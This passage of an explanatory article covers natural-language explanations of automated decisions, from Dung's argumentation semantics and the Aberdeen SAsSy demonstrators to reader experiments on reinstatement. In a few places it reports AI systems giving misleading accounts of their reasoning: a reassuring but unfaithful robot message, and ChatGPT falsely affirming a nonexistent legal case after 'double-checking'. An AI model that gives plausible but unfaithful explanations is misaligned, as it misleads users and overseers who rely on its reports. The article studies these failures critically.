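# Natural-language explanations of AI decisions: how the presentation of an argument affects what people conclude

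## What is a natural-language explanation, and when does it make a system scrutable?

A natural-language explanation is a text in ordinary language that gives reasons for an automated system's decision, recommendation or action. *What do you base that conclusion on?* (Berman, 2026) traces the practice back to MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s that identified the bacteria behind an infection, recommended antibiotics and could list the rules it had used. Today a bank's software may add a sentence of explanation to a loan refusal, and a chatbot will produce a paragraph of reasons for nearly any answer if asked. After reading the explanation, people may appeal the decision, approve the treatment or let the machine carry on. Their conclusions may match what the text supports or go well beyond it, and psychologists, linguists and computer scientists have run experiments to find out which.

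A natural-language explanation can contain very little information. In 2020 the Swedish public employment service introduced a neural network, a model that learns patterns from past cases, to estimate whether a newly registered jobseeker will find work within six months. The estimate helps determine what support the person gets. The standard wording that Berman quotes lists the factors that contributed most, including how long the person has been unemployed and which city they live in. It does not show whether living in that city raised or lowered the person's estimated chances. Caseworkers saw a list of ten factors and had the same trouble. One told interviewers that it was sometimes impossible to understand what "tilts the scale".

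### Premises, conclusions and gaps

Most explanations of decisions take the form of an argument, with premises offered in support of a conclusion. Berman follows the philosopher Stephen Toulmin in dividing the premises into data and warrants. Data are facts about the case, for instance that a patient has mild back pain. A warrant is a general rule that links such facts to the conclusion, for instance that patients with milder pain are more often satisfied with surgery. In the medical and experimental conversations that Berman studied, people often gave only the data or only the warrant. Logicians call an argument with an implicit, or unstated, premise an enthymeme.

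Berman borrows an example from linguistics: "Let's walk along Walnut Street. It's shorter." The listener makes sense of this by assuming that shorter walks are better. But a companion who wants exercise could reject another street because it is *too* short, and the listener would understand that too, by assuming that longer walks are better. In each case the speaker states only a fact about the street, and the listener supplies the rule from what they already believe about walks and about the speaker.

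Berman also distinguishes explanations from arguments by their purpose. An explanation helps the reader understand what a judgement rests on, while an argument is meant to convince the reader of something unsettled. One sentence can do both, so the reader may not be able to tell whether the stated reasons led to the judgement. For example, a doctor who recommends surgery and cites studies may be reporting what persuaded her, or she may be finding respectable support for a hunch.

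### A robot with a battery warning

Suppose a robot is inspecting a tunnel, section by section, while an operator watches from a desk. Near the end a low-battery warning comes up, and the robot carries on. Its planning software holds three arguments:

- **A:** two sections remain, so continue.
- **B:** the battery is low, so turn back.
- **C:** the sensor that gave the warning has a known fault, so the warning does not count.

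Researchers say that one argument *attacks* another when it contradicts the other's conclusion, or one of its premises or assumptions. B attacks A, and C attacks B. Once C has ruled out B, no remaining argument attacks A. The operator's screen shows the message "Continuing inspection. Two sections remain. The low-battery warning came from a sensor with a known fault."

The explanation includes the conclusion and two facts that support it. It leaves out the warrants that the robot should finish its work unless there is a reason not to, and that a warning from a faulty sensor is no reason to stop. It also leaves out any figure for the battery's charge, which is missing from the underlying reasoning too. C removes a reason to think that the battery is low without giving any reason to think that it is full.

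### Scrutability among the aims of explanation

A system is scrutable if people can examine its reasons, question them and correct what is wrong. The word has a narrower meaning in research on recommender systems, the software that suggests films, books or holidays. *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* (Tintarev and Masthoff, 2012) lists scrutability as one of seven aims that an explanation can serve. The robot's message could serve any of the seven.

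| Aim | What the explanation is for | In the robot's case |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Showing how the system works | The operator learns that C removed B |
| Scrutability | Letting users tell the system that it is wrong | The operator can enter that a technician has replaced the sensor |
| Trust | Raising users' confidence in the system | The operator feels easier about leaving the robot alone |
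| Effectiveness | Helping users decide well | The operator stops the robot when it ought to stop, and only then |
| Persuasiveness | Getting users to try or buy | The operator agrees to let it continue |
| Efficiency | Helping users decide faster | The operator makes up her mind in five seconds |
| Satisfaction | Making the system easier or more pleasant to use | The operator likes getting the message |

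Transparency and scrutability are different properties. A robot could be fully transparent, printing its entire chain of reasoning, and still give its operator no way to correct an entry in it. A system that shows the operator only two sentences is fairly scrutable if the operator can ask "why?" of each and delete a false one, even though most of the system stays hidden.

Trust and persuasiveness are effects on the reader, and both can rise even when the system is wrong. Tintarev and Masthoff warn that persuasiveness may lower effectiveness. They add that transparency can raise or lower trust, depending on how much confidence users have in the workings it reveals. An operator who learns that the robot overrides battery warnings may well trust it less, and may be right to do so.

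An explanation can also be useful without being transparent. "It is a funny comedy" can help someone choose a film even if the software picked it because people with similar tastes had liked it. In Tintarev and Masthoff's four studies, which used descriptions of films and cameras, tailoring the text to the features each person cared about made it less helpful for judging the item, contrary to the researchers' expectation. The tailoring may still have left people more satisfied, so a designer who measured only satisfaction might have considered it a success.

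Which aim should take priority depends on the stakes. Berman thinks that a language tutor may reasonably offer the most convincing reason for preferring an idiom, regardless of how the software arrived at its preference, but that a system that assists high-stakes decisions should put openness about the real basis for its output first. Openness seems insufficient for a machine that acts on its own, because somebody also has to be able to stop it.

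### Why Aberdeen took up the problem

The Scrutable Autonomous Systems project (SAsSy), which the University of Aberdeen ran from September 2012 to January 2016, extended the idea from films to autonomous systems. The project defined these as systems that perform tasks without continuous human guidance, such as unmanned vehicles and surgical robots. As such systems do more of their own reasoning, people find it harder to establish why a system acted as it did, which alternatives it considered and why it rejected them. Tintarev and Kutlak (2014), in *SAsSy*, wrote that this leads to unrealistic expectations or lack of trust, with consequences ranging from inefficiency to danger. They also argued that users must be able to spot an undesired action *before* the system carries it out, and to cancel or change it without much effort.

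*Scrutable Plan Enactment via Argumentation and Natural Language Generation*, by Caminada, Kutlak and colleagues, gives perhaps the better reason for making a system scrutable. Software may produce better plans than a person could, but it can plan only with the information it has. The person working with it often knows a fact that the software lacks, but doesn't realize the software lacks it. The system's store of knowledge is too large to read through. Questioning the plan narrows the search, because each justification brings up the few facts on which the plan depends. For example, an operator who knows that a technician replaced the robot's sensor this morning has no reason to mention it until the system cites a sensor fault to justify its plan.

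In a scripted exchange in Tintarev and Kutlak's paper, a delivery driver asks why he cannot take a certain bridge. The answer is that the bridge carries at most 10 tons and his vehicle weighs 15. The weight is wrong, so he deletes it and can enter 5 instead. He learns very little about how the software reasons, but he finds the one false premise that matters to him.

Tintarev, Kutlak and colleagues (2013), in *SAsSy*, named four foundations for a system of this kind:

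- a suitable way of representing plans;
- a form of reasoning that people can follow, for which they proposed argumentation theory, the formal study of arguments that attack one another;
- language generation, which turns logical statements into sentences;
- information presentation, which keeps readers from sinking under the amount of detail that an autonomous system can supply.

Information presentation affects the reader's conclusions most directly. According to the university's description, the project would run experiments on what to emphasise in a plan and "where details are better left unsaid". An explanation has to omit some details, or nobody will read it. But readers may fill the gaps with something false, and formal logic cannot determine which omissions are harmless. Tintarev and Kutlak noted in 2014 that researchers had barely begun to use the psychology of human reasoning to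 check formal rules for accepting arguments.

### Misreporting, misreading and wrong decisions

The robot's message can be wrong about why it acted. Suppose the planning software has a rule never to abandon an inspection with fewer than three sections left, and a separate program adds the line about the sensor because operators find it reassuring. Even if the sensor really is faulty, the line is a false account of why the robot went on. In the usual terms, the message has high *plausibility*, because it seems convincing, but low *faithfulness*, because it does not describe what produced the decision.

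Berman gives a human parallel in which an agency tells Oliver it is refusing him sickness benefit because he could do other jobs. The caseworker's actual reason is that Oliver lives in a neighbourhood with repeated reports of welfare fraud. Oliver can refute the stated reason without addressing the suspicion behind the refusal. Similarly, the operator can correct the sensor's record without changing what the robot does.

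Language models are a particular concern here. Berman argues that a model keeps no record of the inferences behind an answer, so when it has to explain that answer later, it constructs a reason that seems plausible. In 2023 lawyers in New York asked ChatGPT whether a case it had cited was real. The case did not exist, but ChatGPT replied that, on "double-checking", it did exist and appeared in legal databases. The lawyers had done roughly what one would advise a careful user to do, and they got another false answer.

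Readers can also draw false conclusions from a faithful explanation. The operator may read that the sensor is faulty and conclude that the battery has plenty of charge, or that the robot has measured the charge by some other means, though neither is in the text. Berman gives the example of a hypothetical bank that adds up the digits of an applicant's annual income, grants the loan if the sum is even and refuses it if the sum is odd. An applicant earning €31,000 gets the loan because the digits add up to 4, but would be refused after a raise to €32,000 because they would add up to 5. The bank truthfully tells every applicant that it based its decision on income. Applicants will naturally but wrongly assume that the decision depended on whether their income was high enough.

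Real readers do something similar. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of a credit decision. The participants generally read correctly what an explanation contained. When they wanted information it lacked, they often made up an assumption and reasoned from that, for example by treating the shape of a curve that showed how the score changed with one feature as evidence of that feature's importance. Nine interviews cannot establish how common this is, but they show that people can draw mistaken conclusions from an explanation they have read correctly.

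Suppose the message is faithful and the operator understands it exactly, but the robot's records still list the sensor as faulty because nobody updated them after the technician replaced it. The battery really is low. The operator finds the reason sensible and lets the robot continue, and it stops in the tunnel. This is *overreliance*, accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Closer reading would not have prevented it, but a fact from outside the text could have. Because the message names the sensor, a colleague who knew of the replacement could have objected. "All checks complete, continuing" might have persuaded the operator just as well without giving anyone anything to object to.

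### What studies measure

Experimenters cannot observe the operator's thoughts directly, so they ask readers questions or watch what readers do. Their choice of question determines which of these failures they can detect.

**Comprehension** is whether readers have understood the text. An experimenter might test this by asking where the low-battery warning came from. A stricter test adds a question that the text does not settle, such as how much charge is left, and counts "cannot tell" as the right answer. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) describes a test with questions about both *explicated information*, which the explanation communicates, and *unspecified information*, which it does not communicate but readers may infer. A reader could answer every question about explicated information correctly and still assume that the battery is full.

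**Acceptance** is readers' agreement with the conclusion, here about whether the robot should go on. Tintarev and Kutlak point out that evaluations of early expert systems often asked whether explanations made people accept the system or its decisions more readily. Acceptance is almost useless on its own as a measure of scrutability, because more of it is good only when the system is right.

**Confidence** is how sure readers are of the conclusion or of their own understanding, usually measured by a rating on a scale. It can rise for no good reason. Berman cites a 2019 experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which people felt they understood an AI system better once they had an explanation, even when the explanation revealed nothing about how the system worked.

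**Prediction** is readers' ability to work out what the system will do in another case. Researchers use the term *simulatability* for how well an explanation supports such predictions. For example, the operator might face a new case with the same robot, the same warning and the same two sections, but a working sensor. She will correctly predict that the robot turns back if she has understood the role of C, but she will get it wrong if she has only concluded that this robot ignores its battery.

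**Reliance** is what people do with the system's output. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A study has to include cases in which the system errs, because otherwise an operator who approves everything would appear to have excellent judgment.

Tintarev and Masthoff used a procedure from Bilgic and Mooney to measure the quality of people's judgements in this stricter sense. A person rates a film from its explanation, watches the film and rates it again. The error is the first rating minus the second, so a positive result means that the explanation oversold the film. They preferred this to asking people whether an explanation had helped, because the answer may only reflect how much people enjoyed using the system. They also preferred it to using only ratings taken before viewing, which may only reflect how persuasive the text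 was. The equivalent for the robot would be to have the operator estimate the charge from the message and then check a working gauge.

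## How does a system turn its reasoning into a written argument?

The operator read three short sentences based on three arguments in the robot's planning software. To produce such text, a program has to work out which arguments to accept when they conflict, and then put some of the accepted ones into English. The operator sees only the finished text, so she can't tell which of its features come from the reasoning and which come from the writing.

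### Which arguments survive

Most formal work on conflicting arguments uses a theory from Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995). In nonmonotonic reasoning, new information can overturn an old conclusion. Dung took his guiding principle from the saying "The one who has the last word laughs best." In his example, two people from warring countries argue about who is blocking peace talks. The first blames the second's government for not recognising his own. The second replies that the first's government doesn't recognise his either. The first then calls the second's government terrorist, which would justify refusing to recognise it. If the argument ends there, the first speaker wins because he had the last word.

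An *argumentation framework* consists of a set of arguments and an attack relation, which specifies which arguments attack which others. The robot's arguments are A (continue), B (turn back) and C (faulty sensor), where B attacks A and C attacks B. The framework records nothing else, so it leaves out the batteries and sensors that the arguments are about. In *Experiments for Assessing Floating Reinstatement in Argument-based Reasoning*, Rahwan, Bonnefon and colleagues (2010) use an identical framework for three arguments about a bird: Tweety flies because it is a bird (A); Tweety does not fly because it is a penguin (B); the observation that Tweety is a penguin is unreliable (C).

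Dung defines what a reasonable set of accepted arguments looks like in a few steps:

- A set is *conflict-free* if no argument in it attacks another member or itself. {A, C} passes, and {A, B} fails.
- A set *defends* an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. {C} defends A, because C attacks B. An argument without attackers needs no help, so even the empty set defends it.
- A set is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
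- A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that is as large as possible, in that no further arguments can join it without making it inadmissible.

The *grounded extension* is more cautious. Dung writes F(S) for the set of all arguments that S defends, and the grounded extension is the smallest set for which F(S) = S. With finitely many arguments, one can find it by starting from the empty set and applying F repeatedly:

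- F(∅) = {C}, because nothing attacks C.
- F({C}) = {A, C}, because C attacks A's only attacker.
- F({A, C}) = {A, C}, so the process stops.

C is in, B is out because an accepted argument attacks it, and A is back in, which is called *reinstatement*. The only preferred extension is also {A, C}, so the cautious rule and the bolder one give the same result. Such rules are called *argumentation semantics*. In *On the Issue of Reinstatement in Argumentation*, Caminada describes those based on Dung's theory as particular ways of dealing with reinstatement.

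"Continue" and "turn back" contradict each other, so strictly A also attacks B. Designers can resolve this by ranking the rules behind the arguments. In the Aberdeen project's demonstrators, when two arguments attack each other, only the attack from the argument with the preferred rule counts. A sensible designer would rank the battery rule above the rule about finishing the job, so only B's attack on A would remain. Without a ranking, and without C, neither argument would prevail. Dung illustrates this situation with Richard Nixon, who was a Republican and so presumably not a pacifist, but also a Quaker and so presumably a pacifist. The grounded extension is empty, while each conclusion has its own preferred extension.

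### Two excuses that contradict each other

Suppose the robot's records contain two explanations of the warning. C is still the argument that the sensor is faulty, so the warning does not count. A new argument, D, is that the sensor works perfectly and the warning was a test signal from the control desk, so the warning does not count. C and D attack each other, because the sensor cannot be both faulty and working perfectly, and both attack B. Rahwan and colleagues call this pattern *floating reinstatement*.

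Every argument now has an attacker, so F(∅) and the grounded extension are both empty. The preferred extensions are {A, C} and {A, D}. A belongs to both, so it is *sceptically* accepted under preferred semantics. C and D each belong to only one, so they are *credulously* accepted.

| Attacks | Grounded extension | Preferred extensions | Should the robot continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B attacks A | {B} | {B} | No |
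| C attacks B, B attacks A | {A, C} | {A, C} | Yes |
| C and D attack each other and B, B attacks A | Empty | {A, C} and {A, D} | Grounded semantics rejects A; preferred semantics accepts it |

B is also missing from the grounded extension, so rejecting A does not mean accepting B. The robot would have no justified course of action and would need another rule, perhaps to stop and ask.

The case for preferred semantics is that the warning can be disregarded whichever account is true, so the robot doesn't need to determine which one is. But both could be false, and records that contradict themselves about a sensor are weak evidence that the battery is fine. Rahwan and colleagues quote the philosopher John Horty, who said he had done no formal survey but found most people suspicious of a conclusion reached this way.

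The choice of semantics also limits what an honest explanation can contain. Under preferred semantics, the robot could truthfully report, "Either the sensor is faulty or the warning was a test, and in both cases there is no reason to turn back." If it reported only that the sensor was faulty, the operator would think this was established when it is still disputed.

Dung conceded that nobody could formally prove his theory correct. He supported it by showing that it covers several earlier logics of default reasoning, as well as solutions to problems in game theory. This is good evidence that the theory applies widely, but it doesn't show whether ordinary readers accept and reject arguments in line with the theory. Psychologists have since tested this.

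### From a plan to a dialogue

Dung's theory takes arguments as given, but the SAsSy demonstrators built their arguments from rules. Tintarev and Kutlak divide these into strict and defeasible rules. A strict rule, such as "a flooded road is closed", has no exceptions. A defeasible rule, such as "a snow-covered road is closed", usually holds, but not if a plough has cleared the road. The software stores a fact, such as an accident on a bridge, as a rule without conditions.

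The software builds an argument by chaining rules, with the conclusion of one serving as a condition of the next. For example, an accident leads to slow traffic, and slow traffic leads to a different route. The software then looks for arguments that contradict each other's conclusions or show that a rule does not apply, and records these as attacks. Caminada and colleagues also let an argument attack a conclusion whose final step is strict, if the chain leading to it contains a defeasible rule. They thought people would find this more natural than the narrower convention used elsewhere.

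In the demonstrator that Caminada and colleagues describe, the plan is a diagram of actions with forks, which somebody assembled beforehand. The system uses arguments to decide which branch to take at each fork. The explanations therefore cover the choice between branches, but not why the plan offers these branches and no others.

In an example from Tintarev and Kutlak, a delivery driver sets out from Edinburgh for Inverness, with Stirling, Kincardine and Perth as possible next stops. The system proposes Stirling. The driver can ask what he can do next, why the system has rejected an option, and why it treats something as true. When he asks about Perth, the reply is that going through Stirling is faster because the traffic is very slow. When he asks why the traffic is slow, the reply is that there has been an accident on the bridge.

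The first reply omits the location of the slow traffic, which is on the way to Perth. Read on its own, it could almost mean that Stirling is a good choice because the Stirling road is jammed. The driver has to work out where the jam must be for the reason to make sense.

Suppose he knows that the accident has been cleared. He types a command to delete that fact from the system. The argument against the bridge loses its support, and the system goes back to its default, the direct road to Perth. He could have overridden the system and driven to Perth anyway, but the false fact would have remained and could affect the next plan.

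Caminada and colleagues apply the method to a drone that has taken its photographs and should normally return to base, but proposes flying to airfield B instead. The operator asks why it has rejected the base and learns that a malfunction requires an immediate landing. She then asks about airfield A and learns that low visibility rules out a visual landing there. Her third question is whether the drone could land there automatically, and the answer is that the system has detected no instrument landing equipment at A. If she knows that A does have the equipment, she now knows which fact to correct.

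These exchanges rest on a formal proof, a game that determines whether the grounded extension contains an argument. A proponent defends the argument and an opponent attacks it. For the robot, the proponent plays A, the opponent answers with B, and the proponent answers with C. The opponent has no reply and loses, so A stands. If D is in the records, the opponent can answer C with D. The proponent can attack D only with C, which the rules forbid her to repeat, so she loses and A does not stand. A dialogue built on this game can show the user the moves that decided the outcome and leave out the rest of the knowledge base.

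### What the dialogue conceals

The demonstrators deliberately leave out some information. Tintarev and Kutlak's language component removes the exceptions to defeasible rules, on the grounds that such rules are usually true. The driver reads that snow-covered roads are usually closed, but not that ploughed roads are the exception.

This shortens the sentences, but it seems a poor choice in a system that users are meant to be able to scrutinise. A driver who saw a plough go past this morning knows something the system may not, and reading the exception would have prompted him to mention it.

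A dialogue that only moves from one argument to another also leaves out how the rules are ranked. If the battery rule outranks the rule about finishing the inspection, that ranking determines which attack counts, but it isn't part of the arguments. An operator could question every premise and still not discover that somebody had ranked the rules badly.

Users also had to type the software's own symbols, such as "Perth1", rather than ordinary questions. The papers are demonstrations and do not report whether drivers or drone operators understood the answers.

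### The language-generation pipeline

*On Natural Language Generation of Formal Argumentation* (Cerutti, Toniolo and Norman, 2017) uses a standard design by Ehud Reiter and Robert Dale to turn a system's arguments into text. The generator needs a source of knowledge, a goal for the text, a model of the reader and a record of what it has already told them. It then works through three stages.

| Stage | What it settles | In the robot's message |
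|---|---|---|
| Document planning | Which information to include, and in what order | Put the decision first; include the remaining sections and the faulty sensor; omit the rule about turning back |
| Microplanning | Which words and constructions to use, how to refer to things, and which facts share a sentence | Write "a known fault" instead of an error code; give each fact its own sentence |
| Realisation | Grammar, punctuation and layout | Put "come" into the past tense; add capitals and full stops |

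Realisation is the most mechanical stage, and ready-made software can do it. Document planning can change what the operator learns even when the arguments stay the same. The message "Continuing inspection. Two sections remain" gives the winning argument but omits the conflict. An operator who has just seen the battery warning may think that the robot ignores such warnings. If a longer version began "A low battery is normally a reason to turn back," she would know what the robot does when the sensor works.

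Document planning also determines how the parts of the text relate. Cerutti and colleagues use three relations from linguistics: *evidence* and *justify*, in which one passage supports another, and *antithesis*, in which two passages contrast. An attack between arguments can naturally be written as an antithesis, which a word such as "however" can mark. The text needed also depends on whether the generator aims to present one argument, present a whole network, explain why an argument stands, or explain several rival extensions.

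### One argument in several wordings

Cerutti and colleagues use an excerpt from a June 2012 debate about debt on the BBC radio programme *The Moral Maze*. Claire Fox worried that writing off debts would undermine the discipline people need to save. Nick Dearden partly agreed, saying that an economy has to encourage certain kinds of behaviour to run smoothly. He added that massive write-offs had already happened, though not for the people who most needed them.

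One argument in the formal version has a single premise, that the economy needs such incentives, and concludes that people need the discipline to save. A program can state the premise first and put "therefore" before the conclusion, or state the conclusion first and put "indeed" before the premise. It can also leave the connective out, but then the reader has to notice that one sentence supports the other. The robot's message puts the conclusion first and has no connectives. With the premises first and a connective added, it might read, "The low-battery warning came from a sensor with a known fault, and two sections remain. Therefore the inspection will continue."

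"Therefore" and "indeed" may not be equally clear, because "therefore" marks an inference, while "indeed" can also introduce a simple restatement. The formal argument is the same whichever word is used.

The program also has to determine how much to include. In the logic that Cerutti and colleagues use, a proper argument is a pair ⟨Φ, α⟩, where the premises and rules in Φ are enough to derive the claim α and none is superfluous. An *approximate* argument has the same form but may have too many premises or too few. Φ can even be empty, in which case the text is only the claim, such as "Continuing inspection."

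Cerutti and colleagues decide which extra premises to include by adapting a definition of relevant evidence from the US Federal Rules of Evidence. Additional material is relevant if it tends to make the conclusion more or less probable and might advance the debate. Dearden's example of South Korea, where policy had encouraged saving, belongs in the text by this test because it supports the premise about incentives. Cerutti and colleagues call their definition loose, which matters in the robot example. The time since the last charge would easily pass the test, and although it appears nowhere in A, B or C, it could do more than any of them to change the operator's mind.

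An implicit premise gives the program its most delicate choice. Cerutti and colleagues classify the argument about saving as an appeal to an established rule. Such an argument also needs the premise that the rule really is established, and nobody in the debate supplied it. They suggest two ways to end the sentence:

- "although we have no evidence that this is the established rule";
- "and we assume that this is the established rule".

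They recommend saying that evidence is missing in a tool that helps people improve their arguments, and saying that a premise is assumed in a report of a conversation whose participants may already know it. The formal argument can be the same in both cases, but mentioning missing evidence encourages readers to challenge it, while mentioning an assumption encourages them to carry on.

The robot's argument C has a similar gap. A faulty sensor is a reason to ignore the warning only if this fault causes false warnings. The text could add "although nobody has confirmed that this fault causes false warnings" or "assuming that this fault causes false warnings." An operator would probably check more often after reading the first version, but this is a guess, because Cerutti and colleagues propose these choices and do not test them on readers. Later experiments have tested the effects of order and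 length.

Combining arguments can also obscure where they came from. Cerutti and colleagues show how a program might join several arguments into one passage supporting Fox's worry. Some of the premises come from Dearden, who went on to disagree with her, so the passage reads like one person's case although neither speaker made it. Cerutti and colleagues leave open how the text should identify its sources. The same question would arise for a robot whose premises came from a sensor, a maintenance log and a technician's remark, since an operator might trust these to very different degrees.

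In *On Scientific Enquiry and Computational Argumentation*, Cerutti returns to the problem with two weather forecasts. Broadcaster AAA forecasts rain, broadcaster BBB forecasts a cloudy day without rain, and BBB is known to be more accurate. The formal system concludes that it will not rain. One written version of this reasoning lists the three facts and leaves the conclusion to the reader. Another opens with BBB's forecast and then mentions the opposite forecast from AAA, "known to be untrustworthy". A third follows the format of CISpaces, a program for intelligence analysts, and puts the conclusion above a list of the information received.

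Cerutti points out that none of the three versions shows the reasoning that leads from the information to the conclusion. A text could add that the forecasts are incompatible and that BBB's greater accuracy therefore settles the matter, at least tentatively. He presents the versions as different ways to serve one purpose, but the choice of adjective in the second strengthens the case against AAA beyond what the facts support, because a forecaster can be less accurate than a rival without being untrustworthy.

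### When no formal argument lies behind the text

Researchers have extended argument-based explanation well beyond systems that reason with arguments. *Argumentative XAI* (explainable AI), a survey of the field by Čyras, Rago and colleagues (2021), divides the methods by how the arguments relate to the system they explain.

Some explanations are *intrinsic* because the system itself decides by weighing arguments, as the SAsSy demonstrators do. Others are *post-hoc* because researchers build the arguments for a system that works in some other way. A post-hoc explanation is *complete* if the arguments match the system exactly. For example, one method translates a schedule of jobs on machines into a set of arguments, which contains a conflict if the schedule is inefficient. The conflict shows the user which jobs to swap. An *approximate* explanation matches the system only in part, as when researchers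 extract rules from a group of neural networks and use arguments to explain their outputs.

The difference affects how faithful the explanation is to the decision. If the system uses the arguments to make the decision, a premise in the explanation was also used in the decision, unless the text generator distorted it. If the arguments only approximate a neural network, a user may refute one and find that the network's output stays the same, even though the dialogue looks just as orderly as in the first case.

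A language model can write its explanation directly, without a set of arguments or an attack relation. It produces text piece by piece, choosing each piece based on the text before it. This single process determines the content, order and connectives, so there is no separate document plan to inspect. Researchers were moving toward this approach before chatbots became common. El Baff, Wachsmuth and colleagues observed in *Computational Argumentation Synthesis as a Language Modeling Task* (2019) that earlier programs had produced only isolated claims or short summaries of debates.

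The two routes can produce the same sentence. In a pipeline like the one Cerutti and colleagues describe, the program writes "therefore" because the knowledge base contains a rule linking the premise to the conclusion. A language model writes "therefore" because the word fits the passage. It may also correspond to a step that produced the decision, but readers can't tell that from the text.

The demonstrator and a language model also handle corrections differently. When the driver withdraws the claim that there was an accident, the demonstrator recalculates which arguments stand and changes the route because a reason for the original one no longer holds. If he tells a language model that there was no accident, it may well recommend Perth and give a sensible reason, but that would not show that the accident had influenced its original recommendation. The model might have changed its recommendation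 simply because he objected.

The formal approach also has drawbacks. Somebody has to write the rules and keep the facts up to date, and the English it produces can be stiff. Cerutti and colleagues admit that some of their generated text sounds awkward. A language model can answer questions asked in ordinary words, including questions on subjects for which nobody has written rules.

A designer could combine the two by using formal arguments to make the decision and a language model only to phrase those arguments. Somebody would still have to check the phrasing against the arguments, because a model that changed "less accurate" to "untrustworthy" would make the case look stronger even though the rules behind it were the same.

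## Do readers reach the conclusion that the argument supports?

Suppose the text generator gives the operator all three of the robot's arguments in clear English. In Dung's theory, reinstatement gives the argument for continuing the same status as an argument with no attackers. An operator who reasoned this way would be as sure about continuing as if the battery warning had never appeared.

Researchers have tested such arguments on ordinary readers since at least 2010. Readers generally shift their views in the direction the theory predicts, but often by less than it predicts. Two texts with the same logical form can also lead them to different conclusions.

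### An answered objection still lowers confidence

In *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010) tested simple reinstatement on 20 people they approached in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai. In one of their six sets of arguments, argument A is that Alex's car battery isn't working, so the car will halt. B is that the car got a new battery today, so the battery works. C is that the garage was closed today, so nobody changed the battery.

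Each person read A alone, then A with B, then all three together. Each time they rated the conclusion that the car would halt from 1 ("certainly false") to 7 ("certainly true"). Averaged over the six sets, confidence was 5.9 for A alone, 4.0 once B had attacked it, and 5.2 once C had attacked B. B lowered confidence by 1.9 points and C restored 1.2, or about 63% of the loss. The remaining gap of 0.7 was statistically significant.

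Readers ended up less confident than they began, although the theory predicts a full recovery, and seeing an objection fail could even have made them more confident. Rahwan and colleagues suggest that this happened because one objection prompts readers to think of others. People in a reasoning experiment usually go along with what they read, even if they could easily find fault with it. When the experimenter raises an objection, they start to consider their own doubts. C answers the objection about the new battery, but not the objections that readers have since thought of themselves.

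A simpler explanation is that readers still half believed the objection, B, and so had good reason not to restore all their confidence in A, whether or not they thought of other objections. To check their materials, the researchers asked 18 other people to rate the conclusion of B with and without C. Confidence in B fell from 5.1 without C to 4.1 with it, almost exactly the point on the scale labelled "as false as true". In the formal framework C defeats B outright, but these readers still gave B about an even chance. That seems reasonable, because Alex could have changed the battery at home. Another set of arguments relies on the inference that Mary has no speech disorder because she is a singer, which is also inconclusive.

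The experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Participants also saw the three versions in a fixed order, so everyone rated the fully defended argument straight after the attacked one. People who started from their previous answer may have adjusted it too little. With only 20 participants, the 63% figure is a rough estimate.

Rahwan and colleagues suggested that software that argues with people may do better to avoid any topic that would reveal an objection, even if it has an answer ready. This advice is sensible for a persuader but bad for anyone designing a scrutable system. An operator who never heard of the battery warning would stay confident, but she would also have no reason to bring up the replaced sensor. If an answered objection does lead people to think of further objections, a designer who wants errors found should count the lost confidence as a benefit.

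### Two answers that contradict each other

In a second study, Rahwan and colleagues examined floating reinstatement, in which two contradictory arguments counter the same objection. Preferred semantics accepts the original argument here, but grounded semantics does not. The researchers randomly assigned 47 people to arguments with either simple or floating reinstatement.

In one set, Cody is a bird, so Cody flies. The group with simple reinstatement then read that Cody is a rabbit and therefore not a bird. The other group read this and also that Cody is a cat and therefore not a bird. Both groups lost confidence when they read the objection and regained part of it when they read the answer or answers. The researchers found no sign that two contradictory answers restored less confidence than one. Whether people thought one of the two answers was better also made no detectable difference.

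They took this as evidence for preferred semantics, but the result rules out grounded semantics less clearly than it may seem to. Grounded semantics leaves the original conclusion undecided in the floating case, whereas an unanswered objection defeats it, so some recovery is compatible with either rule. The evidence against grounded semantics is that the recovery was as large as in the simple case, and this rests on failing to find a difference between two small groups.

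The subject of the argument may matter here as well. Cody is not a bird whether he is a rabbit or a cat. In another of the four sets, somebody saw Stephen at the scene of a crime. One alibi is that he was at dinner with his family, and the other is that he was at a football match with friends. The two sets have the same logical form, but a detective who heard both alibis would probably become more suspicious of Stephen. Rahwan and colleagues averaged the ratings over all four sets, so their results do not show whether readers also became more suspicious.

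### One logical form, four subjects

*Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans* (Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren, 2014) reports a larger experiment, funded by the SAsSy project, that deliberately varied the subject. The researchers wrote eight short texts about a weather forecast, a political debate, the purchase of a used car and a romantic relationship. They took the underlying arguments from a formal system that Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor designed for legal reasoning. In this system, people can argue about which of two rules should be preferred, as well as about the facts.

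Each subject had a *base* text and an *extended* text. In the base text, speakers AAA and BBB reach opposite conclusions, and there is a reason to prefer BBB, so BBB wins under the formal theory. For example, politician AAA argues that the citizens of Region X will be poorer if it becomes independent. BBB, a financial expert, then presents a document that scientifically shows they will not be.

The extended text adds one more argument. In the political debate, the moderator points out that more recent research by several economists disputes BBB's document. This makes AAA's argument plausible again but does not establish it, so the right answer is that the text does not settle the question.

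The researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Of the 366 who began, 199 failed a short English test and six did not finish, leaving 161. Each person read one text and then chose between AAA's conclusion, BBB's conclusion and "cannot determine". The table gives the percentage who chose each answer.

| Subject | Base: AAA | Base: BBB | Base: undecided | Extended: AAA | Extended: BBB | Extended: undecided |
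|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 5.0 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 15.8 | 21.1 | 63.2 |
| Politics | 5.3 | 63.2 | 31.6 | 21.1 | 10.5 | 68.4 |
| Buying a car | 0.0 | 68.2 | 31.8 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 52.4 |
| Romance | 12.5 | 68.8 | 18.8 | 48.0 | 36.0 | 16.0 |

These percentages correspond to whole numbers of people, and those counts reproduce the statistics that Cerutti and colleagues report. In the base cases, 48 of 77 readers (62%) sided with BBB, as the theory predicts. In the extended cases, 40 of 84 (48%) were undecided. This was the largest group but not a majority, although Cerutti and colleagues call it one. Their test compared the answers with an even three-way split, so it can show that one answer was more popular than chance would explain, but not that most people gave it.

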